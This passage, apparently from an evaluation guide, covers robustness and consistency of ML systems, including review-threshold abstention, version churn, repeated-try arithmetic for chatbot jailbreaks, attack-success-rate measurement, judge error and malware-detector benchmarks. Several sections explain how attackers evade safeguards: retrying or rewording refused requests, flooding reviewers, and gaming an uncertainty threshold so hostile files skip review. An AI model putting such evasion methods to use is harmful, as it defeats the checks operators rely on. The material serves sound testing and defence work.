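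The scores were mostly unrelated. For most pairs, R² was below 0.2, so one score accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. Among the few exceptions, models that coped better with shifted data also tended to be better calibrated, and more accurate models tended to be slightly less robust to attack.

CSET's summary of the study says that almost all changes to training improved only one measure at a time, and names pre-training as the most promising exception. Developers who use pre-training start from a model already trained on a related task and adapt it to their own. The paper itself reports better results for other methods than the summary does. Combining several models improved every score except the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Training on altered pictures improved calibration in the best models, but the summary reports no clear improvement.

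These results are compatible with the low correlations, because Corso and colleagues removed the average effect of each group of methods before comparing scores. A method can raise several scores together even if those scores are only weakly correlated among models built with that method. Only adversarial training consistently made models more robust to attack, so a buyer who needs that robustness can't infer it from the other four scores.

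The study provides limited evidence about security. It tested only image classifiers, and only attacks that made small changes to pictures. Its unfamiliar inputs were mostly pictures from very different tasks, such as satellite photographs shown to an animal classifier, but an attacker would choose inputs that are less obviously unfamiliar.

### Attackers who blend in or flood the reviewers

Abstention may offer little protection against attackers, who can make a hostile input look familiar. In the experiment with cats and dogs, the network treated even unaltered pictures of dogs as familiar. An attacker who can query the model can also keep changing a file until the model gives it the wrong label with high confidence.

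Abstention can still make the attacker's job harder, because the attacker must find a wrong answer that the model is confident enough to give. The right measure is the share of inputs for which some allowed change produces such an answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs, the model was wrong on 480 after the attack. If the attacker could get a confident wrong answer on only 300 of those, abstention would prevent the other 180 errors. Many attack programs stop at the first wrong answer, confident or not, so testers need a program that keeps searching for confident wrong answers.

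The opposite tactic is to send more odd but harmless files than reviewers can handle. The system must then either hold the unreviewed files in a queue, which blocks legitimate work, or let them through, which can admit hostile files too.

Adjusting the threshold to keep the workload steady creates another weakness. Herzog and colleagues set the threshold at the 2,400th highest uncertainty score from the previous six months. An attacker who submitted 400 apps a month for six months, all with higher uncertainty scores than any genuine app, would account for all of the top 2,400 scores. The next month, genuine apps with the usual range of scores would all fall below the threshold, so none would go to a reviewer. The attacker's apps would add only about 9% to the average monthly traffic in the study.

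Operators can limit how many referrals each sender causes, review similar files as a group, and treat a sudden rise in odd inputs as an alarm. They can also reserve some reviews for a random sample of the files the model accepted. These random checks don't depend on the confidence score, so an attacker can't avoid them by making a file look familiar. They are not very sensitive, though. If 40 checks in a month find no mistakes, the error rate among accepted files could still be as high as about 7%.

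## Consistency of a model's answers

A malware filter that blocks a file today and lets the same file through tomorrow is inconsistent, even if its average error rates stay the same. A model is consistent if it gives the same output despite changes that should not affect the answer. Four such changes matter most.

| What changes | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The run | A user sends a chatbot the same request five times | Agreement rate between runs, or share of tasks that succeed on all k tries |
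| The training run | A developer trains two filters on the same files from different random starting points | Share of inputs on which the copies disagree |
| The version | A vendor updates a filter | Churn, the share of answers that change |
| The form of the input | An attacker rewords a request or repackages a file | Share of inputs that the model gets right in every form |

### Repeated runs

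An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as searching the web or changing a booking. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of attempts. One always succeeds on the same 80 of 100 tasks and always fails on the rest. The other has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Over five runs, the first agent succeeds every time on 80 tasks, but the second does so on only about 33, since 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. An operator can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but can't do this with the second, which could fail any task.

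Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. The tasks were 165 general research problems and 26 airline customer-service requests. Where possible, the researchers switched off the random choice of words. Results still varied, for reasons such as rounding errors that depend on how busy the server is. Their measure for T tasks is

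outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where pₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeed. A task scores 1 if all five runs end the same way, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

Current consistency scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* range from 0.55 to 0.87. A score of 0.55 means that between 47% and 70% of tasks had mixed results, with the agent succeeding on some attempts and failing on others. Even at 0.87, 14% to 20% of tasks had mixed results. Scores in the original preprint were too low because the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study did not test attacks, but if a chatbot's refusals varied in the same way, an attacker would have reason to repeat a refused request.

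### Why equally accurate models differ

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. They then tested the copies on ordinary photographs, heavily altered versions of these, and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

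| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on altered ones. Pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet. Copies of a larger classifier that had first learned from a much bigger collection disagreed less often, but still on 6% and 25% respectively.

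D'Amour and colleagues attribute these differences to underspecification, which means that the training data and the usual accuracy test do not determine a single model. They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. A β of 0.3 a day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days. Early case counts therefore fit both pairs of values equally well, but the first pair implies that 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second implies about 4.5%.

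When a neural network has more adjustable numbers than training examples, many settings fit the data equally well, and the random seed helps determine which one training arrives at. The resulting models agree where the data constrain them but can differ elsewhere, and an attacker can look for inputs there. D'Amour and colleagues show this mathematically for a simple type of network. A small shift in the inputs, designed against one network, tripled its error but hardly affected another that was just as accurate on ordinary data. A developer who retrains a model therefore has to repeat the attack tests, even if only the seed has changed. The same variation makes it harder to check a model's records by rebuilding it.

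Fifty copies are only a sample of the models that training could have produced. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, searched for the worst disagreement among all the simple linear models that were nearly as accurate as the best one. Predictive multiplicity is their term for the existence of nearly equally accurate models that give conflicting answers. They measure it in two ways:

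- discrepancy is the largest share of answers that could change if the developer switched to one competing model
- ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competing model gives a different answer

On a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend, a model just 1% less accurate than the best one made a different prediction from it for more than 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which of the competing models the developer chose.

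Accuracy limits how often two models can disagree. They can disagree about a case only if at least one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If the best model has error rate R and a competitor's is at most ε higher, discrepancy is at most 2R + ε. Marx and colleagues state this limit for the training data, but it holds for any set of cases on which both error rates are known. The EMBER2024 filter is wrong on about 3.3% of its test files, so an equally accurate replacement could differ on up to 6.5% of them. If an attack raised both error rates to 50%, the limit would be 100%, and ordinary accuracy would not indicate how far the two filters agree.

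A developer could have a model abstain wherever a competing model disagrees with it. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) points out that the abstention rate would then equal the ambiguity, which is 44% of cases in the reoffending example. An option that takes less computation is to train one extra copy and review the cases where the two differ most. In tests on chemistry data, *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) found that this was better than a single model's own uncertainty at identifying the answers most likely to change on retraining.

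### Churn between versions

Churn between an old model and a new one on n inputs is

churn = (1/n) Σ 1[f_old(xᵢ) ≠ f_new(xᵢ)]

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of an update that raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. Churn is 1% if the new model keeps every right answer and corrects another 1%, but 19% if the two models' mistakes don't overlap. Retraining a neural network on the same data also changes some of its answers, so *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) treats the difference between two retrained copies as a minimum for the difference between versions.

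Churn counts corrections and new mistakes together, so security teams need to separate them. A negative flip is an input that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The change in accuracy is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate. An update that corrects 2% of answers and breaks 1% raises accuracy by one point. An update that corrects 10% and breaks 9% raises it by the same amount but gives attackers nine times as many new mistakes to exploit.

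*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni et al., 2025) measured negative flips in detectors that learn from each new batch of apps without full retraining. After an update, the detectors missed up to 3% to 6% of the malware they had caught before, sometimes even though their average performance had improved. At those rates, an attacker could resubmit 1,000 blocked malicious apps after each update and get 30 to 60 through. Antivirus products also keep signatures of known malware, which would stop exact copies, but a slight modification can defeat a signature. Ghiani and colleagues roughly halved the negative flips by penalising the new model during training when its outputs moved away from the old model's, especially on examples that the old model had classified correctly.

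Updates to language models also break answers that used to be right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved between 43 and 125, and the new versions failed 10 to 17 of these, so each update lost at least 8% of the old successes. They looked for a signal that would predict these failures, but the best one depended on the task and the update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This repairs some of the broken answers but also brings back some of the old version's mistakes, and only one of three cases they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points.

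An update meant to improve security can have the same effect. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) found that image classifiers with higher robust accuracy than their predecessors still failed on some inputs where attacks on the predecessors had not worked. They counted these cases by running a new attack against each version, so some may be weaknesses that the attack on the old version missed.

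### Equivalent inputs

Rewording a request or repackaging a file should not change the model's answer, so testers can run several equivalent versions of each input. The strictest measure is the share of inputs that the model gets right in every version, which is robust accuracy with S(x) limited to the versions tested. Average accuracy across the versions can be far higher. Suppose a chatbot refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests in each of five wordings. If it fails on the same five requests each time, it refuses 95 in all five wordings. But if it fails on a different five in each wording, it refuses only 75 in all of them, and an attacker who tries every wording can get answers to the other 25.

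Language models can be inconsistent even on simple pairs of questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered whether one place was south of another in eight of ten tries. When the places were swapped, it was right in only three of ten. In the other seven, its reasoning was correct until the final yes-or-no answer.

To test agents, Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five rewordings of each task, with the typos and abbreviations that real users produce. Their score is the accuracy on the rewordings divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. On the tracker it ranges from 0.76 to 0.96. The agent that scored 0.96 also had the lowest consistency between repeated runs, 0.55. This is possible because the score compares only totals, so an agent that solved one half of the tasks in the original wording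 and only the other half after rewording would score 1.

*The Adversarial Machine Learning Conundrum* (Usama, Qadir and colleagues, 2019) proposed a measure with a similar weakness, called "inference stability", which compares the distribution of a model's outputs before and after an attack. If an attack made a filter pass 50 malicious files it used to block and block 50 harmless files it used to pass, the distribution would stay the same. Testers have to compare the model's outputs for each input and its altered version to see such changes.

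### What an attacker gains by retrying

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a certain request 1% of the time. The chance that it refuses 100 times in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so an attacker who sends the request 100 times has about a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer. In general, with a chance p on each try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In this example, a test that sends each request once would record a 1% attack success rate, so single-try and many-try scores are not comparable.

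The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that each has the same chance of success. If the 1% is an average over different requests, the formula can greatly overstate what an attacker gains by repeating one of them. For example, if half of all requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do, 100 tries at a randomly chosen request have a 43% chance of at least one success. If one request in 100 always succeeds and the others never do, the chance stays at 1% however many times the attacker repeats the request. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula suggests. Operators can also limit the number of tries. If they block an account after ten tries, its chance of success at 1% per try is only 9.6%, although an attacker may have many accounts.

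The same calculation shows when a consistent filter is safer. One hypothetical filter always gives the same answer for the same file and passes 1% of malicious files. Another decides afresh each time and has a 1% chance of passing any malicious file. Both have a true positive rate of 99%.

| What the attacker does | Filter with fixed answers | Filter that decides afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Sends one file 100 times to one company | 1% chance of success | 63% chance of success |
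| Sends 100 unrelated files once each to one company | 63% chance of success | 63% chance of success |
| Sends a file that has already passed once to 1,000 companies with the same filter | All 1,000 copies pass | About 10 copies pass |

Fixed answers protect best against an attacker who can't easily vary the attack. They offer no advantage against one who can easily produce new files and needs only one success, and they are much worse when the attacker wants to reuse a success. The operator of the second filter could store the filter's first answer for each file, so that resubmitting the same file would not change the result. But an attacker could change one byte that has no effect on the program, and the filter would treat the file as new.

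### When consistency is a weakness

A model can be consistently wrong. The least accurate agent on Princeton's tracker succeeds in only 16.7% of attempts, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 is higher than most other agents', largely because it usually fails. A filter that passes every file would be perfectly consistent across repeated runs, retrained copies, new versions and repackaged files. Consistency scores are therefore useful only alongside accuracy, or in a measure that combines the two, such as the share of tasks the model completes successfully on every run.

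Some changes of answer are also desirable. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) separates two reasons a chatbot might change its answer during a conversation. In one test, the model starts with a right answer and the user objects without offering new information. In the other, the model starts with a wrong answer and the user supplies relevant evidence. A model that never changed its answer would do perfectly on the first test and fail the second completely. The first test is closer to the threat a chatbot faces under attack, since attackers can easily use repeated pressure to seek a forbidden answer, but they can also invent evidence.

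Identical copies of a model fail on the same inputs, so adding copies as extra checks doesn't help. If three filters each miss 10% of malware, a majority vote among them misses 2.8% when their mistakes are independent, but still 10% when the filters are identical.

Retraining with a new seed makes copies less alike, but they still share many mistakes. The 50 image classifiers were each wrong on about 24% of ordinary photographs, and pairs disagreed on 16%. Two equally accurate classifiers are each wrong alone equally often, so each was wrong alone on at most 8% of the photographs. Both were therefore wrong on at least 16%, which is at least two-thirds of each classifier's mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would have been wrong on only about 6%. Rabanser and colleagues note a similar problem with groups of AI agents, which often share training data and fail in related ways.

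Usama and colleagues describe how inputs designed to fool one model will often mislead others too, even models with very different designs. In the calculation by D'Amour and colleagues, an attack on one network barely affected its twin, but that result concerns a particular kind of shift in a simple network, and the attacker had no reason to make the attack work on both. An attacker who expects to face several models can look for inputs that fool them all.

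Some defenders add randomness, for example by resizing an image at random before classifying it. The attacker then can't be sure how the model will process an input. But randomness can also mask gradients, which makes attack programs fail without removing the model's mistakes. An attacker can often get around the randomness by averaging over many random draws and designing an input that works on most of them.

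A vendor with five different filters could choose one at random for each file. A malicious file that beats only one of them would get through 20% of the time, so sending it once to each of 1,000 companies would succeed about 200 times. If the attacker sent it ten times to the same company, the chance of it getting through at least once would be 89%. The vendor could instead give each company one of the five filters permanently, without revealing which, so that answers stay fixed within a company but vary between companies. The file would still get through at about 200 companies, but sending it again to the other 800 would achieve nothing. This works only to the extent that the filters have different weaknesses, which the vendor can check by counting how many of the attacks that beat one filter also beat the others.

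## When two systems' scores can be compared

Developers and buyers often rank chatbots by attack success rate, the share of attack goals that a judge, usually another program, decides the attackers reached. A chatbot with a rate of 40% may not be safer than one with a rate of 65%, because their tests may have measured different things, or measured the same thing badly.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions that together make such a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the quantities the two scores are meant to estimate, called estimands, are worth comparing. Measurement validity requires that each score is a sound estimate of its estimand. In medicine, for example, it would be a mistake to compare the share of patients alive two years after a new treatment with the share alive three years after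 an old one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise but wouldn't fix the comparison.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Four choices determine the estimand:

- The goal distribution is the population of things attackers want, such as all the harmful requests a public chatbot might receive, and how common each one is. The requests in a test are a sample from it.
- The success criterion determines which responses count as harmful. The judge in a test only approximates it.
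- The attack conditions are the limits that the threat model sets on attackers. They also cover whether attackers prepared their attacks on the system under test or on a different one.
- The aggregation rule turns several attempts at one goal into a single success or failure.

An attack success rate is usually the share of requests that succeed, not the share of attempts, so it depends on the aggregation rule, which combines the responses to each request into one result. If a test collects one response per request, the rate estimates the average chance that a single response is harmful. If a test collects several responses and counts the request as a success when any of them is harmful, the rate estimates the average chance of at least one harmful response, which rises with the number of tries.

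Researchers also use the same name for different rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found two papers that report a "Top-1" rate. One counts an attack goal as reached if any of several attack templates works on it. The other reports the success rate of the single best template. If ten templates each work on a different ten of 100 goals, the first rule gives 100% and the second gives 10%.

Success criteria vary too. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled a response harmful if the chatbot tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) counted only concrete steps that someone could carry out. A chatbot that gave useless instructions would do badly by the first criterion and well by the second.

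### One response against the best of 392

Huang and colleagues compared two methods of attacking Llama 2, an open chatbot model from Meta. With method A, they collected 392 responses to each request and had a program pick the one most likely to count as a success. With method B, they collected one response to each request. Method A had a success rate of 0.89 and method B had 0.31, so they concluded that A was more effective. But a request with only a 1% chance of getting a harmful response on each try has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries.

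Chouldechova and colleagues suggest also giving method B 392 tries. Nobody has shown how it would then score, so method A may still be better, but the published figures don't establish that.

They also repeated part of the experiment, collecting 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 model settings. For one of the models, the single-response rate stayed near 0.2 under most settings, but the best-of-49 rate varied widely because the settings changed how the chance of success was spread across requests. If 20 requests in 100 always succeed and the rest never do, both rates are 20%. If 15 always succeed, 50 succeed one time in ten and 35 never do, the single-response rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is about 65%.

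Elaborate attacks can also look better than they are when they get more tries than the unaltered requests they are compared with. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attack methods on eight models, giving each method about 50 tries per request. For comparison, they sent each request once, unaltered, and 31% succeeded on the smaller Llama 2 chatbot. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests to that chatbot 50 times each, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88%, and most of the others had stayed below 60%.

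The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. Repeated tries also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a chatbot that never gives a harmful response still has a best-of-50 rate of about 39%. Judge error may therefore account for some of the 83% and some of the rates for the 17 methods. Even so, a new attack that gets 50 tries should have to beat 50 tries with the unaltered request.

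### Requests that broke no policy

Chu and colleagues designed their 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, with ten in each of 16 categories. In some categories, more than 80% of the unaltered requests succeeded on the first try. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, including one for tips on using adult dating apps and another about how subscriptions to adult websites work.

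They then compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one request, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two. Several asked whether the chatbot could do something, such as write campaign material, without asking it to. Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on two OpenAI models despite the company's ban.

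Harmless requests can also reverse a ranking. Suppose 30 of 100 supposedly harmful requests are harmless. Chatbot A answers all 30 and five of the 70 harmful ones, for an attack success rate of 35%. Chatbot B answers 15 of the harmless requests and 15 of the harmful ones, for a rate of 30%. B has the better score, although it gives three times as many harmful answers.

Antivirus testers have a rule for this problem. A contributor to Virus Bulletin (2018) argued that comparative tests should leave out a joke program that shouts an embarrassing sentence through the computer's speakers, because an antivirus product could reasonably block it or allow it.

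If a chatbot answers 60% of harmful requests about crime and 30% of those about hate speech, the crime requests in the test may have been easier to get answered. Comparing the two categories makes sense if both sets of requests are samples of what users really ask, because the rates then show which kind of harmful request succeeds more often in use.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Let α be the true success rate, the share of responses that meet the success criterion. The judge flags some of the harmful responses (its true positive rate, TPR) and some of the harmless ones (its false positive rate, FPR). Harmful responses make up α of the total and harmless ones make up 1 − α, so on average

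measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each system, but its mistakes differ between the two systems. Their figures imply the following error rates.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's true positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
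| Judge's false positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Measured success rate | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

System B looks much less safe than A, although the two are equally safe. With those error rates, true rates of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B would give measured rates of 0.49 and 0.57, reversing their order. Using the same judge for both systems is therefore not enough to make their scores comparable, even if its overall accuracy is the same for both.

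Judges make different mistakes on different systems. Andriushchenko and colleagues scored one attack on two Claude models with two judges. A judge based on fixed rules gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Riegler and colleagues made 225 attacks on each of two older chatbots. Automated judges put the success rate at 60.9% for GPT-4o and 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. One of the researchers then read every response the judges had counted as a success. By that check, 45.8% of the attacks on GPT-4o had produced usable harmful content, and none of those on Claude had. The judges had often mistaken Claude's carefully structured refusals for compliance.

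The check was not ideal because each chatbot had a different judge, and the one person who read the responses did not record individual decisions. But two automated graders that applied a published scoring guide to every response also gave much higher rates for GPT-4o (43% and 44%) than for Claude (12% and 5%).

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four judges on responses from four models under five kinds of attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' accuracy was often close to chance. With unaltered requests, one judge correctly judged 45% of one model's responses and 58% of another's. These figures probably understate how well judges do overall, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals. But mistakes on flagged responses are the ones that inflate attack success rates. In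 one comparison, the attack with the highest measured rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false positives.

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the equation for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of the responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this sample. In one of its examples, about 200 labelled responses are enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. By the same formula, systems A and B above would each need roughly 650 labelled responses, even if the judge scored an unlimited number.

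Labelling only one system's responses and using the same error rates to correct both systems' scores saves work, but it can make the comparison less accurate. In an example from Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, one of two language models was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other on biology questions. An automated judge scored it 12.7 points lower, and correcting the scores with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so when a judge barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, a small mistake in the error rates causes a large one in the result. A different correction, with separate labels for each model, put the more accurate model ahead but overstated its lead at 14 to 15 points. Fiedler advises reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are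 poor or differ widely.

Judge error also matters when the judge finds no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of AI agents that carry out transactions, points out that this result puts no limit on the true failure rate unless people have independently checked the judge. If the judge catches only one harmful response in five, the upper limit on the true rate from 520 responses with no judged failures rises from about 0.58% to about 2.9%.

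### Malware filters from different vendors

The same conditions apply to malware filters, with files in place of requests.

| Choice | For a malware filter |
|---|---|
| Goal distribution | Which kinds of malware, from which dates |
| Success criterion | The altered file passes the filter and still does its harm |
| Attack conditions | What the attacker knows, how much of the file may change, how many submissions are allowed |
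| Aggregation rule | One altered version of each file, or any of several |

Testers also have to set the filters to similar false positive rates, or their detection rates won't be comparable. For intrusion detectors, *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) similarly asks researchers to state how many alerts staff can review and what those alerts should cover, such as at least one alert for every attack campaign.

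Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 malware detectors under shared conditions in *EXE-Bench*. They trained every detector on the same files from 2017 or earlier and, where possible, set its threshold to a 1% false positive rate. They tested the detectors on files from the same period and on files dated 2019 to 2022. They also attacked the detectors with altered malware, allowing up to 500 queries per file. The robustness score is the area under a curve of detection rate against the number of bytes changed, scaled from 0 to 1. The table shows four of the detectors.

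| Detector | F1, same period | F1, later files | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmberGBDT | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

The four score almost the same on files from the same period. A buyer who saw only that column might choose MalConv, which did far worse than EmberGBDT on later files and under attack.

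Even here, conditions were not equal for every detector. Some of the 30 came with robustness certificates that might have become invalid if their thresholds changed, so Ponte and colleagues did not adjust them. Attacking these detectors directly would also have taken too much computing, so the team tested them only on files made to fool other detectors. Their robustness scores are therefore probably too high.

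The overall ranking also depends on whether speed is included. Ponte and colleagues average the three scores with a fourth for speed. Leaving out speed moves one detector from 22nd place to fourth, so a company that can hold files for a few seconds might rank the detectors very differently from one that can't.

EXE-Bench compares designs, so every detector had the same training data. A buyer is comparing finished products, and each vendor's training data is part of its product. The test files should be newer than every product's last update, so that no vendor has trained on them, and the settings should be the ones the buyer will use. The testing laboratory AV-Comparatives explains in *Which settings and conditions are used for your tests?* that it leaves consumer products on their default settings because most home users do, with one exception for potentially unwanted programs. It notes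 that administrators usually configure business products.

VirusTotal advises against comparing antivirus products by which ones flag a file on its service. Its *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?* explains that the service runs command-line versions of the products, which may lack protections in the desktop versions, such as monitoring what a program does. VirusTotal says elsewhere that vendors also often configure their products differently for the service, for example with more aggressive detection rules.

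Labels based on other antivirus products, like those in EMBER2024, can also distort a comparison. If only one product detects a new threat and the others still miss it at the later scan, the test counts that correct detection as a false positive.

Attack success rates for malware detectors also need a common denominator. *More Is Never Less* (2026) counts attacks only on malware that a detector flagged before the attacker altered it, and uses the detector's F1 score to account for malware it had already missed. This isolates the effect of the attack, but the rates can mislead when detectors flag different files. Suppose detector X catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files and an attacker gets 450 of those past it, a success rate of 50%. Detector Y catches only the 300 easiest files and the attacker gets 90 of those past it, a rate of 30%. Y has the lower attack success rate, but after the attack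 it catches only 210 files, while X catches 450.

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attack only files that every detector in the comparison catches. This is fair to all the detectors, but it covers only easy files, and the weakest detector largely determines which ones remain. Between 54 and 541 files were left, depending on the month and the threshold. For a buyer, a more useful measure is the share of all malicious files that a detector still catches after the attack, because it has the same denominator for every detector and reflects the files the detector misses without an attack.

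### The same attacks or adapted ones

If every system faces the same inputs, none can score higher because its test set was easier. But developers who have seen a fixed test can train their system on it. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a company that runs the same test on two versions of a system, unaware that its developers had added the test to the new version's training data. The two scores aren't comparable, even though the company followed the same procedure both times.

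The same inputs may not be equally hard for every system. If testers develop attacks against system A and replay them against system B, only A faces attacks designed for it.

The choice of attack can also determine which defence looks best, as Li, Akil and Bertino found when they tested defences against two attacks. In the file attack, the attacker alters the program file and sees only the detector's score. In the input attack, the attacker knows the detector fully and alters the numbers it receives as input. Against an undefended detector, the file attack succeeded 13% of the time and the input attack every time. Training against the file attack cut its success rate to 3–5%, but the input attack still succeeded every time. Training against the input attack cut its success rate to as little as 3%, but did not reliably help against the file attack. A test using only one attack would therefore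 favour whichever defence was trained against it. The file attack is more realistic, because altered input numbers may not correspond to any working program.

Attacks adapted to each system are closer to what a determined attacker would do, but they are much harder to standardise, since no two systems face the same inputs. One solution is to fix the attacker's limits and leave the choice of inputs open. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) does this by tuning the attack settings to each defence and reporting attack success within a stated number of changes to a file's features. For human attackers, testers could fix the number of teams, the hours and queries each team gets, and what the teams may know about the system.

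Even with equal hours, a team may attack one system more effectively because it knows that vendor's design better or because it learned something useful from attacking the other system first. Testers can reduce these effects by using several teams and having them attack the systems in random order, but skilled teams are expensive. If three of five teams break one system and one of five breaks the other, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about a quarter of the time.

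An adapted attack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and two upper bounds don't determine a ranking. If attacks leave one model with an accuracy of 52% and another with 45%, a better attack on the first could reverse the order. The ranking is certain for the tested inputs only if one model's accuracy under attack is below the other's certified accuracy. RobustBench's rankings, which combine standard and adaptive attacks, are fairest for models that people have tried equally hard to break. People have had less time to attack a new model.

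### Secret tests and their limits

Keeping the test inputs secret makes it harder for developers to train on them. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) explains how public inputs can undermine a test of whether a model can find security flaws in software. If the flaw was in the training data, the model may recall the solution. If the flaw is public but was not in the training data, a model with internet access can look it up. Cutting off access prevents the lookup but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers have the internet. New, unpublished tasks avoid both problems until someone publishes them.

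Refreshing a test keeps it current as attackers change their methods. AV-TEST updates the attacks in its Advanced Threat Protection test every two months, according to its *Cyberattacks ransomware and infostealers hijacking a Windows automation tool*. The March and April 2026 round covered 17 security products.

Testers can keep the inputs secret and still publish their rules. The *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), from the industry body Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), describes how testers and vendors should behave. The laboratory AVLab used AMTSO's template to publish a test plan, *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026). In September 2026, AMTSO approved guidelines for testing security products that use AI agents.

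Keeping a test secret has limits, however. Running the test can reveal it, because requests to a hosted chatbot pass through its developer's servers and many antivirus products send suspicious files to their vendors. Even without seeing the inputs, a vendor that receives its score after every attempt can submit many versions of its system and keep the one that scores best.

A secret test is also harder to check. Chouldechova and colleagues found the harmless requests about dating apps because Chu and colleagues had published all 160 requests in their test. If those requests had been secret, buyers would have had to trust the attack success rates. Testers can publish each set of requests after retiring it so that outsiders can find mistakes, but buyers may already have acted on the results by then.

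Refreshing the inputs makes scores hard to compare over time. If a filter catches 96% of attacks in March and 92% in May, either the filter has become worse or the attacks have become harder. Testers can find out which by running the March version on the May attacks, if the vendor still offers that version and it doesn't rely on a database that has since changed.

Finally, a secret test still uses the same inputs for every system. Secrecy prevents developers from preparing for those inputs, but the test doesn't show what an attacker could do by studying one system for a month.

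### Comparing products before buying

Gekker and colleagues advise starting with the decision that a test will inform. A company choosing a malware filter might care most about ransomware, be able to handle 100 false alarms a day, and want to withstand an attacker who can submit 1,000 altered files. It can then ask each vendor what share of recent ransomware would get past the filter under those limits. The company can't get that share from an accuracy figure or from a detection rate at a different false positive rate.

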